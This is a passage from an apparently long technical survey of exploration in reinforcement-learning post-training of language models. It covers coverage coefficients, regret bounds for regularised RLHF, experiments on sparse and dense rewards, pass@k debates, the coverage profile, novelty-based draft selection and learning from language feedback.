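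I find the assumption about what the features contain harder to accept. SpannerSampling uses only the features to choose which drafts to score. Suppose a correct proof and a proof with one subtle mistake have nearly the same features. Once the learner has scored some flawed proofs, the correct one's features are no longer new, so the first phase discards it unscored. The hidden article in the previous section caused the same kind of failure, even though a linear function fitted every reward to within 0.1. Online DPO scores every draft it samples, so it would at least score the correct proof if the model ever wrote it.

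Foster and colleagues expect their results to extend fairly easily to classes with a small eluder dimension, but say it is less clear how to handle realistic models such as transformers.

### Exploring one token at a time

A response can be very improbable even when none of its tokens is. If each token in a 20-token response has probability ½ under the base model, the complete response appears about once in a million samples. Foster and colleagues define a token-level coverage coefficient, which compares the target policy with the base model one token at a time, given the text so far. In this example it is at most 2, whereas the coefficient for complete responses can be 2^20.

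Their algorithm, MTSS (multi-turn SpannerSampling), needs polynomially many samples in the token-level coefficient. It works backwards from the last token. At each position, it collects a small set of informative partial responses, returns to them, tries continuations, and fits a separate set of weights. The same method works if each step is a longer piece of text, such as one lemma of a proof, because the number of samples doesn't depend on how many steps are possible at each position. Foster and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, since the other polynomial factors are much worse than in SpannerSampling.

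The gain requires the stronger assumption that, at every point in a response, the target policy's preferences for the next token are linear in the features. The features of a half-finished response must therefore already show how promising it is. Linear rewards for complete responses don't guarantee this. Foster and colleagues consider the condition fairly minimal for models that write token by token. It is still demanding when the only reward is for complete success, since the features would have to distinguish ten correct steps of a proof from nine correct steps and a mistake. And if a correct response must start with a token that the base model almost never writes, the token-level coefficient is as large as the other one.

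*The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) studies what a learner gains just from being able to return to a partial response (prefix) and sample the next token there. In the main example, a hidden path of H tokens runs through the tree of possible responses. The base model slightly favours the correct next token while it is on the path, but gives all tokens the same probability after one wrong token.

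Suppose there are ten possible tokens at each step, the correct one has probability ½, and the path is 40 tokens long. A learner that must start every response from the beginning needs at least 1.8 × 10^11 responses to reliably distinguish two models whose paths differ only in the last token. Seeing the probability of every next token along the way doesn't help, because the two models behave identically until a response gets the first 39 tokens right. A learner that can return to prefixes samples 107 next tokens at each step, keeps the most frequent one and moves on. This takes 4,280 single-token samples and finds the whole path with probability at least 99%.

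Rege then adds a reward for a single response, which follows the path and ends in one of two tokens that the base model makes equally likely. A learner with access to prefixes follows the path as before and needs only one reward query to find out which ending is right. Without that access, a learner with any fixed number of reward queries needs a number of responses that grows exponentially with H. This is compatible with the sampling bound of Foster and colleagues, which counts complete responses.

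The example makes access to prefixes look more powerful than it may be in practice. The correct token is always the most probable one, so greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, would also follow the path. The reward also has to grow with the length of the response, or it would have little effect on the target policy. With β = 0.05 and a path of 40 tokens before the ending, the reward has to be about 1.6.

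Rege gives another example where greedy decoding fails. The most probable token is the same everywhere, and the useful information is which token is second most probable. Sampling at chosen prefixes or reading the model's probabilities reveals it. But each branching point needs at least one query, and a full tree of depth 20 has about a million branching points.

### Logarithmic regret and its constants

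The penalty for leaving the base model also reduces the loss from small estimation errors. A policy π falls short of the target π* by exactly β·KL(π ‖ π*). If two responses are equally probable under the base model and the learner misjudges the difference between their rewards by e, it loses at most e²/(8β). For e = 0.01 and β = 0.05, that is 0.00025. A learner that picks the response with the higher estimated reward can lose the full 0.01.

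Because the loss depends on squared errors, regret relative to the target policy can grow like log T instead of √T, as it did for the sampling learners of Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 prove such bounds for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the learner usually sees which of two responses a person prefers. The bounds differ greatly in how they depend on β.

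*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the learner doesn't need optimism. In each round, it draws one response from the policy that would be optimal if its current estimates were right and another from the base model, then learns which one the rater prefers. Without a penalty, a greedy learner can permanently abandon a good action after one bad trial. The penalty prevents this by keeping the probability of every response at least e^(−1/β) times its probability under the base model.

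For β = 0.05, though, this minimum is only 2 × 10^(−9) of the base model's probability, and the regret bound reflects it:

Regret ≲ e^(1/β) · Edim · log( |F|·T/δ )

The first factor is again e^20, the upper limit on the coverage coefficient. The logarithmic bound falls below a bound of order d√T for linear rewards only after more than e^40 rounds, or about 2 × 10^17. The same paper's bounds for learning from a fixed dataset contain e^(2/β) if preferences are assumed to follow from underlying rewards and e^(8/β) otherwise. For β = 0.05, these are e^40 and e^160.

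Wu and colleagues support their theory with simulations in which greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than optimism. The simulations used six actions and β = 1, which makes the exponential factor just 2.7, so they don't show how greedy sampling behaves when β is small.

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, avoid the exponential factor for greedy sampling by assuming more about the preferences. The probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends on a d × d matrix of weights, applied to the features of both. This allows for circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Regret is of order

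d⁴ · (log T)² / ( β · C_min )

up to further logarithms, where C_min depends on how well the features of the available responses cover all directions. The proof works for any strongly convex penalty, not only the KL divergence. The price is the factor d⁴. Lee and colleagues also prove a bound of order d²·√(T/C_min) for the same algorithm. With ten features and β = 0.05, the logarithmic bound overtakes it only after about 3 × 10^12 rounds, even if C_min is 1.

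Optimism gives a much better constant. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, analyse a learner that adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimated reward. They cover a whole family of penalties, and for the KL divergence their bound reduces to

Regret ≲ (1/β) · Edim · log( |F|·T/δ )

so e^20 becomes 20. To calculate the bonus, the learner has to find the two reward functions that disagree most about a new pair of responses relative to their disagreement on past pairs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this can be computationally demanding, and they propose a second algorithm that avoids it.

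The bound also counts only the rater's judgements. In each round, the learner must draw a response from a reweighted version of the base model. With rejection sampling, a single response can take on the order of e^20 drafts, none of which count toward the regret.

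## Experiments: what sparse rewards teach a language model

Suppose a language model answers a question correctly with probability p, and only correct answers earn a reward. According to the theory in the previous section, a learner needs about 1/p samples before its first success, although clever exploration can reduce how many of those samples it has to score. The best test is to change p and keep the rest of the training the same. Comparing one model before and after training gives weaker evidence, because several explanations predict the same result.

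### One sentence, four models

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, changed p directly. They trained four Qwen models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, to write a film line that compares life to a box of chocolates. The task needs no reasoning, and a program can check whether a response contains the line. They used 10,000 samples to estimate each model's probability of writing it.

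They started from three versions of each model. The first was the unmodified base model. They fine-tuned the second on film quotations, with the target line making up a fifth of the examples, so that it wrote the line more often. They trained the third away from the line until it stopped appearing. All three versions then received the same sparse reward, which was 0 for a response without the line and between 0.5 and 1 for a response with it, with less for extra text.

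| Model | Base model, before training | Base model, after | Raised probability, before training | Raised probability, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100% |

The suppressed versions of all four models stayed at 0%.

Qwen3-8B is the largest of the four, but its base version never wrote the line, so it never earned a reward. Once fine-tuning had raised the probability to 42.8%, the same reward training took it to 100%. Neither size nor architecture can explain that difference. This comparison is a real test of the theory, because Clay and colleagues changed the starting probability within each model. (The fine-tuning also taught the models to write film quotations in general, so it changed slightly more than p.)

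The rows in the middle are harder to interpret. Clay and colleagues write that Qwen3-1.7B failed entirely, but their table shows a twentyfold rise, from 0.48% to 10.0%. They also describe a strict threshold for sparse rewards, which the theory doesn't predict. At 0.48%, the line turns up about once in 210 samples, which is rare but often enough for a training run to find it. Qwen2-7B took about 40 training steps to make visible progress. If that delay grows in proportion to 1/p, Qwen3-1.7B would take about 290 steps. Slow learning could look like a threshold if the run ends too early.

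The line may still be possible even if the measured success rate is 0.00%. If a model fails 10,000 times in a row, its probability of success is very likely below 0.03%, but it could be one in 50,000 or one in 10^20. The theory treats these cases very differently, but the experiment can't distinguish them.

### When every attempt fails

The most common way to train on automatically checked answers is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, often eight. GRPO then makes a response more or less probable according to its advantage:

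advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6, and each of the seven wrong ones has an advantage of about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that such a prompt contributes nothing to the part of the update that depends on rewards.

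GRPO compares responses only within their group, so a group of eight failures does not make the model more likely to try a different approach. This makes GRPO less efficient than the bandit learners in earlier sections, which learn something even from a score of 0.

With p = 3.52%, as for Qwen2-7B, about one in four groups of eight contains a success. With p = 0.48%, about one in 26 does, and with p below 0.03%, fewer than one in 400 do. The model can still improve on such a prompt if training on other prompts helps. The film-line experiment had no easier task for it to learn from.

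### Partial credit for a sentence and a maths problem

Clay and colleagues also tried dense rewards, which give partial credit. For the film line, they used edit distance, the smallest number of letters to insert, delete or replace to turn the response into the target. They divided this distance by the length of the longer text and subtracted the result from 1 to get the reward.

With partial credit, Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% instead of 10.0%, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0% instead of 0.71%. But the base version of Qwen3-8B stayed at 0%, as did every suppressed model. Clay and colleagues conclude that dense rewards can teach behavior that the base model has almost no chance of producing. Their results for the sentence support a weaker claim, since partial credit helped only models that already wrote it occasionally.

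Edit distance is also an imperfect substitute for writing the exact line. One wrong letter in this 68-character line still earns 0.985, so correcting it barely raises the reward. Clay and colleagues suspect this is why some models that started with a raised probability ended up writing the exact line less often with the dense reward than with the sparse one.

Their second task was a single problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. It asks how many pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy

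12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). The first factor is 0 for 51 pairs and the second for 67. Both counts include the pair (0, 0), so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117.

For the dense reward, a 32-billion-parameter language model checked each solution for five specific steps. Setting up the factorisation earned 0.05, and later steps earned more, up to 0.25 for subtracting the pair counted twice. The correct answer earned 1. An answer of 118, which results from forgetting the subtraction, earned 0.6. Clay and colleagues deducted points when a solution kept returning to the same steps, because models can otherwise collect partial credit by repeating early ones.

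The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 128 attempts.

| Training | Base model | Raised probability | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 26.6% | 0% |
| Sparse reward | 10.2% | 85.9% | 0% |
| Dense reward | 92.2% | 86.7% | 0% |

With the sparse reward, the base model went from 5 correct answers in 128 to 13, a difference that sampling noise could just about explain. With the dense reward, which gave partial credit, it reached 118, far more than noise could explain. However, the judge's five steps were specific to this problem, and whoever wrote them had to know the solution. The dense reward therefore gave the model much information that a verdict of right or wrong does not contain.

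The suppressed model never gave the correct answer, but with partial credit its average reward rose to about 0.6. Clay and colleagues take this as evidence that it relearned the intermediate steps. A model that answered 118 every time would also average 0.6, so the suppressed model may have learned to stop at the near miss with the highest reward.

All this evidence comes from one sentence, one maths problem and models of at most 8 billion parameters. It shows that a low starting probability can stop sparse-reward training, but not how low the probability has to be in a large system that trains on thousands of related problems.

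### Higher accuracy from random scores

Accuracy can also rise when the rewards contain no information. Shao and others reported in 2025 that Qwen models got better at maths after training on random rewards. Clay and colleagues reproduced this for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 100 maths prompts. When they used 10,000 varied prompts instead, the model barely improved on one maths benchmark and got worse on another.

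Training on even the narrow set of prompts harmed the maths performance of OLMo 3, an open model from a different developer. After 400 steps of training with random scores on 100 maths prompts, its accuracy on school maths fell from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge hardly changed.

Clay and colleagues give the same explanation for both results. The model writes its most probable answers most often, so these answers receive the most random rewards. Training on a small set of prompts repeats this many times and makes these answers even more frequent, which helps only if they are mostly correct. A rise in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that rewards corrected the model's mistakes.

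### Does training add solutions or only make them more frequent?

Researchers disagree about whether reward training teaches a model anything new, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the question as still debated. Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the expected pass@k for that problem is

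1 − (1 − p)^k

For k = 256, the chance of at least one correct answer is 92% if p is 1%, 23% if p is 0.1%, and 0.03% if p is one in a million. The coverage coefficient for a problem with a right-or-wrong reward is about 1/p, so pass@256 roughly measures the share of problems with a coefficient below a few hundred.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their reward-trained versions, mainly on maths but also on programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. When Yue and colleagues trained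 a model themselves, the share of training problems it solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved within 256 attempts fell.

They conclude that reward training makes the base model's correct solutions more frequent without adding new ones. To support this, they measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, using perplexity, which is low when a model gives the tokens of a text high probability on average. The trained model's answers had about the same perplexity as the answers the base model is most likely to write. But this check covered only two competition problems, with 16 answers from each model to each problem.

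A base model could also reach a correct number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest problems it solved. On one school-maths benchmark, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one answer with valid reasoning, as did five of six on the harder AIME problems. Guessing therefore explains little of the result.

The rise in pass@1 agrees with the theory, but the fall in pass@256 does not follow from it. On every problem, the target policy in the previous section gives correct answers at least as much probability as the base model does, so its pass@k can't be lower for any k. Without a penalty for moving away from the base model, as in Yue and colleagues' own training runs, the best policy would solve every solvable problem on the first attempt. A fall in pass@256 therefore means that training did not reach its target policy.

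Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the loss to problems that the base model rarely solves. Correct answers to these problems don't appear reliably in the groups sampled for training, and ordinary GRPO loses some of them. To test this, Zhou sharpened the model only on prompts where the base model had given enough correct answers, and held it close to the base model on the risky ones. In three training runs, this did better than ordinary GRPO both at pass@1 and with many samples. This is stronger evidence than the curves alone, because Zhou changed the suspected cause and the loss shrank.

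*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-maths problems for which a 1.5-billion-parameter model's most probable answer was wrong before reward training and right afterwards. The base model solved each of the 29 within 64 samples. This agrees with Yue and colleagues, but it is a weak test because the base model solved these problems in 23.5% of individual attempts.

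### Results from 2026 with 256 attempts

In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026) trained two Qwen3 models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On four sets of competition problems, pass@256 fell for the 1.7-billion-parameter model but rose slightly for the 4-billion-parameter one. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports a much larger rise for a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications of what programs should do. Cai and colleagues trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on maths and found almost no change on average.

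| Source | Model size | Pass@256 before reward training | Pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilkes and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 51.2% | 48.3% |
| Dilkes and colleagues | 4 billion | 63.3% | 64.2% |
| Cai and colleagues, average of five models | 7–8 billion | 49.0% | 48.5% |
| *AuXSpec* | 27 billion | 85.7% | 96.3% |

The first two rows are based on 120 problems and one trained model of each size. The fall for the smaller model is equivalent to three or four problems, and the rise for the larger model is equivalent to one.

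Dilkes and colleagues attribute the difference between the two to the length limit on answers. Before training, 21.6% of the 4-billion-parameter model's answers were cut off at the limit, compared with 1.2% afterwards. Training therefore turned some unfinished answers into complete ones, which could offset a loss of variety. What a base model can solve also depends on the prompt. Dilkes and colleagues found that adding short hints about strategy raised the untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 51.2% to 54.4% but lowered the larger untrained model's from 63.3% to 55.8%.

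The average in the third row combines very different results. Over three benchmarks, Qwen3-8B gained about 14 percentage points and a Llama model lost about 15. Together, these results contradict both the rule that reward training always narrows a model and the rule that it never does.

The 27-billion-parameter model is the clearest counterexample to the claim that base models catch up with reward-trained models when given enough attempts. After reward training, it solved 33 problems that its starting model missed in 256 attempts, while the starting model solved only one that the trained model missed. Even with 256 attempts, the starting model did worse than the trained model with eight.

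Still, this does not prove that the 33 solutions were new. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts. The gap between the two models also narrowed from 13.0 to 10.6 points between 128 and 256 attempts, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve. The starting model had already been fine-tuned on the task, so it differed from a plain base model.

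The results can also depend on how long training runs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* describes a run whose accuracy seemed to level off at 30.0% but reached 40.8% after 2,000 more steps. That figure isn't pass@k at large k, so the extra training may only have made solutions the model could already produce more frequent. *AuXSpec* cites a 2025 result by Liu and others in which prolonged training expanded the set of solvable problems most where the starting model was weak. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for longer could overtake the base model.

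Cai and colleagues obtained a larger and more consistent gain by adding solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per training problem to find problems at the edge of the model's ability. They then fine-tuned the model on the teacher's solutions to about 20 of them and continued with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the base models had missed in 256 attempts, but missed 38 that the base models had solved.

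This fits the theory, because the teacher's solutions can make the model more likely to try approaches it would otherwise hardly ever try. But the method also changed which problems the model trained on, so this is not a clean test of the theory. It also doesn't show that scores alone can expand what a model solves. Yue and colleagues likewise found that training on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k at every k they tested.

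### The coverage profile

If the base model's probability of success matters so much, developers would like to know it before they begin reward training. The usual measure of pre-training is cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the next token in its training text. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, show why this can be a poor guide and propose the coverage profile instead:

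Cov_N = the probability that a response y drawn from π has π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ≥ N

Here π is the distribution that the model should cover, such as a distribution over good solutions, and π₀ is the pre-trained model. The coverage profile Cov_N is the share of responses drawn from π that are at least N times less likely under π₀ than under π. It is 0 for every N above the coverage coefficient C, which is the largest ratio of π to π₀. C depends on the worst prompt, whereas the coverage profile weights even a very hard prompt by how often it occurs.

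Chen and colleagues prove that drawing on the order of N responses and keeping the best gives a shortfall in reward, compared with π, of order Cov_N. A good coverage profile is therefore both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling. For training methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

Cross-entropy differs from the KL divergence between π and π₀ only by a constant that doesn't depend on the model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀), while Cov_N depends on how often the ratio is very large. The two can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose 90% of good solutions use algebra and 10% use geometry, and compare two models:

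- Model A makes all good solutions 100 times too rare and spends the rest of its probability on useless text. Its KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6.
- Model B writes algebraic solutions almost every time but makes geometric ones a billion times too rare. Its KL divergence is only about 2.0.

Model B has the lower loss. But in 1,000 samples, Model A produces about ten good solutions, about one in ten of them geometric, so its Cov_1000 is 0. Model B has a Cov_1000 of 10% and will almost certainly never produce the geometric solution that a problem may need.

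A low KL divergence does guarantee some coverage, through the inequality

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e)

but the guarantee is weak for long responses, because KL divergence adds up over tokens. An average of 0.01 per token gives 10 for a response of 1,000 tokens. To guarantee that Cov_N is at most 10%, N then has to be about 10^44.

Chen and colleagues prove that next-token prediction can achieve good coverage long before its loss becomes small. In their simplest example, there are two possible responses, one common and one rare. If the rare one has probability 1 in 1,000, a training set of 500 examples contains none of it about 60% of the time. When that happens, the fitted model gives the rare response probability 0, and the KL divergence is infinite. But the model still covers the common response, which occurs 99.9% of the time, so Cov_N is only 0.1% for any moderate N.

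In experiments on a graph reasoning task with a known true distribution, the models' KL divergence fell steadily during training, but their coverage sometimes got worse, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss wasn't always the best one for repeated sampling. At large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than KL divergence did. With longer responses, KL divergence grew in proportion to length, while coverage at the end of training stayed about the same.

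A theorem implies the link between coverage and pass@N, so it was expected in the data. The finding that coverage can get worse as the loss improves is more informative. But nobody can calculate the coverage profile of an ordinary pre-trained model, because the true distribution of its training text is unknown. Chen and colleagues therefore propose substitutes, such as a tournament between checkpoints, that need only samples and the models' own probabilities.

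### Choosing drafts by their hidden states

SpannerSampling, the algorithm from the previous section, requests a score for a draft only if the draft's features are new. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) tests a simplified version of this idea on real models. The features in this version come from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally before choosing each token.

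For each draft, they take the hidden state in the last layer at every token and average over the draft. They compress the average to 512 numbers with a random projection and subtract the mean over all drafts for the same question. The result is a feature vector h. Its novelty is

hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h,  where Σ = λI + the sum of hⱼhⱼᵀ over drafts already chosen

which is the square of LinUCB's margin without the factor c. Suppose λ = 1 and the method has chosen one draft whose vector has length 3. An identical draft then has a novelty of 0.9, while a draft of the same length in a perpendicular direction has a novelty of 9. The method always takes the draft with the highest novelty next.

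Tuyls and colleagues did not train any models in their first set of experiments. For each question, a model wrote 6,400 drafts, or 8,192 for AIME problems. They then picked drafts either by novelty or at random, and counted how many a checker had to examine before it found a correct one. They used Qwen, Llama, Phi and Mistral models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on three maths benchmarks, a programming benchmark and the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24.

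For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, choosing by novelty made checking more than 50% more efficient on four of the five tasks. The gain was largest on hard questions. On the hardest Game of 24 questions, choosing by novelty cut the number of checks for Phi-4 to about a third. Averaging the hidden states over the draft worked more than twice as well as using only the last hidden state.

The largest gain was in protein design. Choosing at random took an average of 240 checks to find a plausible protein, while choosing by novelty took 6.7. These checks used a program that predicts protein structure instead of the laboratory work a real check would require.

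Because both methods choose from the same drafts, these experiments directly test whether a model's own features can reduce the number of reward queries. They do not test the mathematical bounds, which assume rewards are linear in the features. The number of samples also stays as high as before, and no way of choosing among the 6,400 drafts helps if none of them is correct.

The method didn't help weak models such as Qwen-2.5-0.5B and sometimes made them worse, perhaps because their hidden states don't separate good approaches from bad ones. It also didn't help when Tuyls and colleagues generated the drafts at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent. They suspect that the incoherent text this produces looks new but is no more likely to be correct.

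To avoid writing thousands of drafts, another version steers the model towards novelty at every token. On 200 hard maths questions, it solved fewer than ordinary sampling when both had few attempts, and overtook it only after roughly 500 to 640 attempts.

Finally, Tuyls and colleagues added the bonus to GRPO training of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Each response earned its usual reward of 0 or 1, plus 0.01 times its novelty within the group. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, the resulting model solved as many problems with 80 attempts as the ordinary GRPO model did with 256. On the three maths benchmarks they tested, it kept or improved the base model's pass@k at large k, which ordinary GRPO reduced. Its answers were less probable under the base model than the ordinary GRPO model's answers, so it did more than repeat the base model's most probable solutions. But less probable answers aren't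 necessarily new methods.

Tuyls and colleagues set the bonus to zero whenever all eight responses to a question were wrong, because they found that it otherwise hurt performance. A model trained with ordinary GRPO learns nothing from those questions, and exploration would be most valuable there. In its current form, the bonus helps a model keep several ways of solving problems it sometimes gets right, but does not directly help with problems it never solves.

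## Feedback that says more than a score

Suppose someone has to guess an eight-letter password and finds out only whether each guess is right or wrong. There are 26^8 possible passwords, about 2 × 10^11, and a wrong guess rules out only itself, so the search takes about 10^11 guesses on average. If the guesser also finds out which positions are right, 26 guesses are enough. The guesser tries AAAAAAAA, then BBBBBBBB, and so on up to YYYYYYYY. Any position still unknown must be Z, so the guesser can enter the correct password by the 26th guess.

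The two versions differ only in their feedback. In both, one guess earns 1 and all the others earn 0. In the cheating code, the learner had to take special low-reward actions to get information, but here every guess provides some.

The extra information can come as a number instead of words. If the guesser learns only how many positions are right, about 200 guesses are enough. Changing one letter raises the count if the new letter is right, lowers it if the old letter was right, and otherwise leaves it the same, so each position takes at most 24 changes. Partial credit, as in the film-line experiment, can give a learner this kind of information.

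### The transfer eluder dimension

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that gets feedback in words and never sees its reward. A hypothesis η is a text, such as "the password is MONARCHY", that determines the reward r_η(a) of every action a and the feedback it would produce. The learner checks hypotheses with a verifier, a function ℓ(a, o, η) that is 0 if feedback o on action a is consistent with η and is otherwise a penalty of at most 1.

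The transfer eluder dimension differs from the ordinary one in what a hypothesis has to fit before it is wrong about the next reward, which is all earlier *feedback* instead of all earlier rewards. Write η* for the true hypothesis. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions a₁, …, aₘ such that, for every i, some hypothesis η satisfies

Σ_{j<i} ( excess loss of η on aⱼ ) ≤ ε²  and  | r_η(aᵢ) − r_η*(aᵢ) | > ε

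The excess loss is η's average verifier loss on the true feedback minus the lowest average loss of any hypothesis. As before, the definition takes the longest sequence over all scales from ε upwards and all choices of η*.

For the password, let the verifier return 1 for any contradiction and 0 otherwise. The dimension is 26^8 − 1 if the feedback shows only whether the whole guess is right. If it shows which positions are right, a guess that fits all the feedback so far must have, in every unsolved position, a letter not yet tried there. Such a guess can be wrong at most 25 times, so the dimension is 25. Any sequence of these guesses therefore reaches the password within 26 guesses, even without the alphabetical plan.

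Xu and colleagues calculate the dimension for a solution with H steps and S options per step, where only a completely correct solution earns a reward. The last column applies their formulas to the password.

| Feedback on an attempt | Transfer eluder dimension, up to constants | H = 8, S = 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are right | S^H | 2 × 10^11 |
| Position of the first mistake | S·H | 208 |
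| First mistake and its correction | H | 8 |
| The full solution | 1 | 1 |

The results in the two middle rows need the definition given above because their proofs keep the true hypothesis fixed. Xu and colleagues instead compare any two hypotheses, and the pair may change from one action to the next. Under their definition, suppose the guesser learns the position of the first mistake and tries all passwords in alphabetical order. Before almost every guess, two passwords that differ only in their last letter fit all the earlier feedback equally well, so the sequence is again about 2 × 10^11 long. The result in the third row fails under their definition in a similar way. A regret bound needs only the version with the true hypothesis fixed.

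By this measure, feedback in words is no harder to learn from than scores if the verifier distinguishes hypotheses at least as well as their rewards do. The transfer eluder dimension is then at most the ordinary eluder dimension, after rescaling the loss.

### What the learner has to be able to check

Xu and colleagues' algorithm, HELiX, works like generalized UCB, with the verifier's loss in place of squared error. If the same action is best under all remaining hypotheses, HELiX takes it. This additional rule matters when the feedback identifies the best action but gives no information about rewards. In that case, the transfer eluder dimension can be infinite even though the problem is trivial.

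Leaving out logarithms of T, the regret bound is

Regret ≲ T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √(transfer eluder dimension)

where N is the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart. If the verifier's loss is a squared error in predicted rewards, the bound improves to the square root of T · log N · dimension. For the password with marked positions, log N is about 26. The general bound then guarantees an average loss of 0.1 only after about 1.6 × 10^8 guesses, because it allows for very noisy feedback. With exact feedback, the guesser loses at most 25 in total.

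The guarantee requires a verifier that detects contradictions. It can be wrong about individual messages, but the true hypothesis must have the lowest loss on average. If the true hypothesis can exceed the lowest loss by Δ, the regret bound grows by about √Δ per round, or about 0.1 when Δ = 0.01. As with a biased rater, more feedback won't remove this error. The learner also needs a mapping from each hypothesis to the rewards it implies, and its set of hypotheses must contain the true one, which is the counterpart of realizability.

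Xu and colleagues tested HELiX with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on the games Battleship and Minesweeper. In Battleship, the model had 20 shots to sink three hidden ships, and after each shot it was told whether it had hit and shown the updated board. HELiX had the model propose three hypotheses with an action for each, then score every action under every hypothesis. HELiX earned more reward than a baseline in which the model reasoned once and acted, and more than a version without the rule for unanimous actions.

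HELiX used 4.0 times as many tokens as the baseline in Battleship and 3.7 times as many in Minesweeper, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation. Both methods read the same feedback, so the experiment tests a way of exploring and doesn't compare verbal feedback with scores.

To check the assumption about the verifier, Xu and colleagues reviewed ten Battleship games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the model's three candidates in 96% of steps. Three candidates can't include the exact position of every ship that often, so the reviewers must have accepted partial descriptions. The published transcripts also show that hypotheses and good actions can be only loosely connected. In one, the model gives a shot at A5 the top score because a two-cell ship might be there, although the game has no two-cell ship. In another, a shot at A5 hits a five-cell ship.

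### Scores for unfinished responses

For a language model, the counterpart of marked positions is a score for each partial response. The ideal score, V*, is the average weight of the complete responses that the base model would write from that point. Each response has weight e^(f*/β), as in the target policy. If a sampler had V*, it could draw each next step with probability proportional to the base model's probability times V*. It would then follow the target policy exactly, without writing whole responses and discarding nearly all of them.

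Calculating V* is usually intractable, so developers train an approximation V̂. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, ask how accurate V̂ must be. Their sampler can draw next steps from the base model after any partial response and look up that response's V̂. For complete responses, V̂ equals the true weight.

Suppose first that one more step changes V̂ by a factor of at most L, and that nothing else is known about it. Zhu and Lu prove that, in the worst case, a sampler then needs time of at least order

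L^(2H/3)

for responses of H steps, even if it only has to come within ⅓ of the target policy in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event). For L = 2 and H = 100, that is about 10^20.

To escape this bound, V̂ must have a small Bellman error, which means that the score of a partial response and the average score after one more step of the base model differ by a factor of at most 1 + ε. If V̂ gives half a proof a score of 0.6, the next step may raise the score to 0.9 or lower it to 0.3, but the average should stay close to 0.6. A scorer that gives every partial proof a high score and lowers the score for mistakes only at the end violates this condition.

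With Bellman error ε, the lower bound becomes (1 + ε)^(2H/3). For H = 100 steps, it is about 570 if ε is 0.1 and only about 2 if ε is 0.01. For 1,000 steps, ε = 0.1 gives about 4 × 10^27. To keep the bound small as responses get longer, the error per step must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/H.

When ε is of order 1/H, Zhu and Lu prove that sequential Monte Carlo takes polynomial time. This method extends many drafts in parallel. After every step, it copies drafts whose scores have risen and drops drafts whose scores have fallen. To come within δ of the target policy, it is enough to keep

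L⁶ · H · (1 + ε)^(6(H−1)) / (2δ)

drafts. For L = 2, H = 100, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, that is about 12 million drafts, so "polynomial" doesn't mean cheap. A second method writes one guided draft at a time and accepts or rejects it by comparison with the last accepted one. Its time is of order L·H³, up to logarithms.

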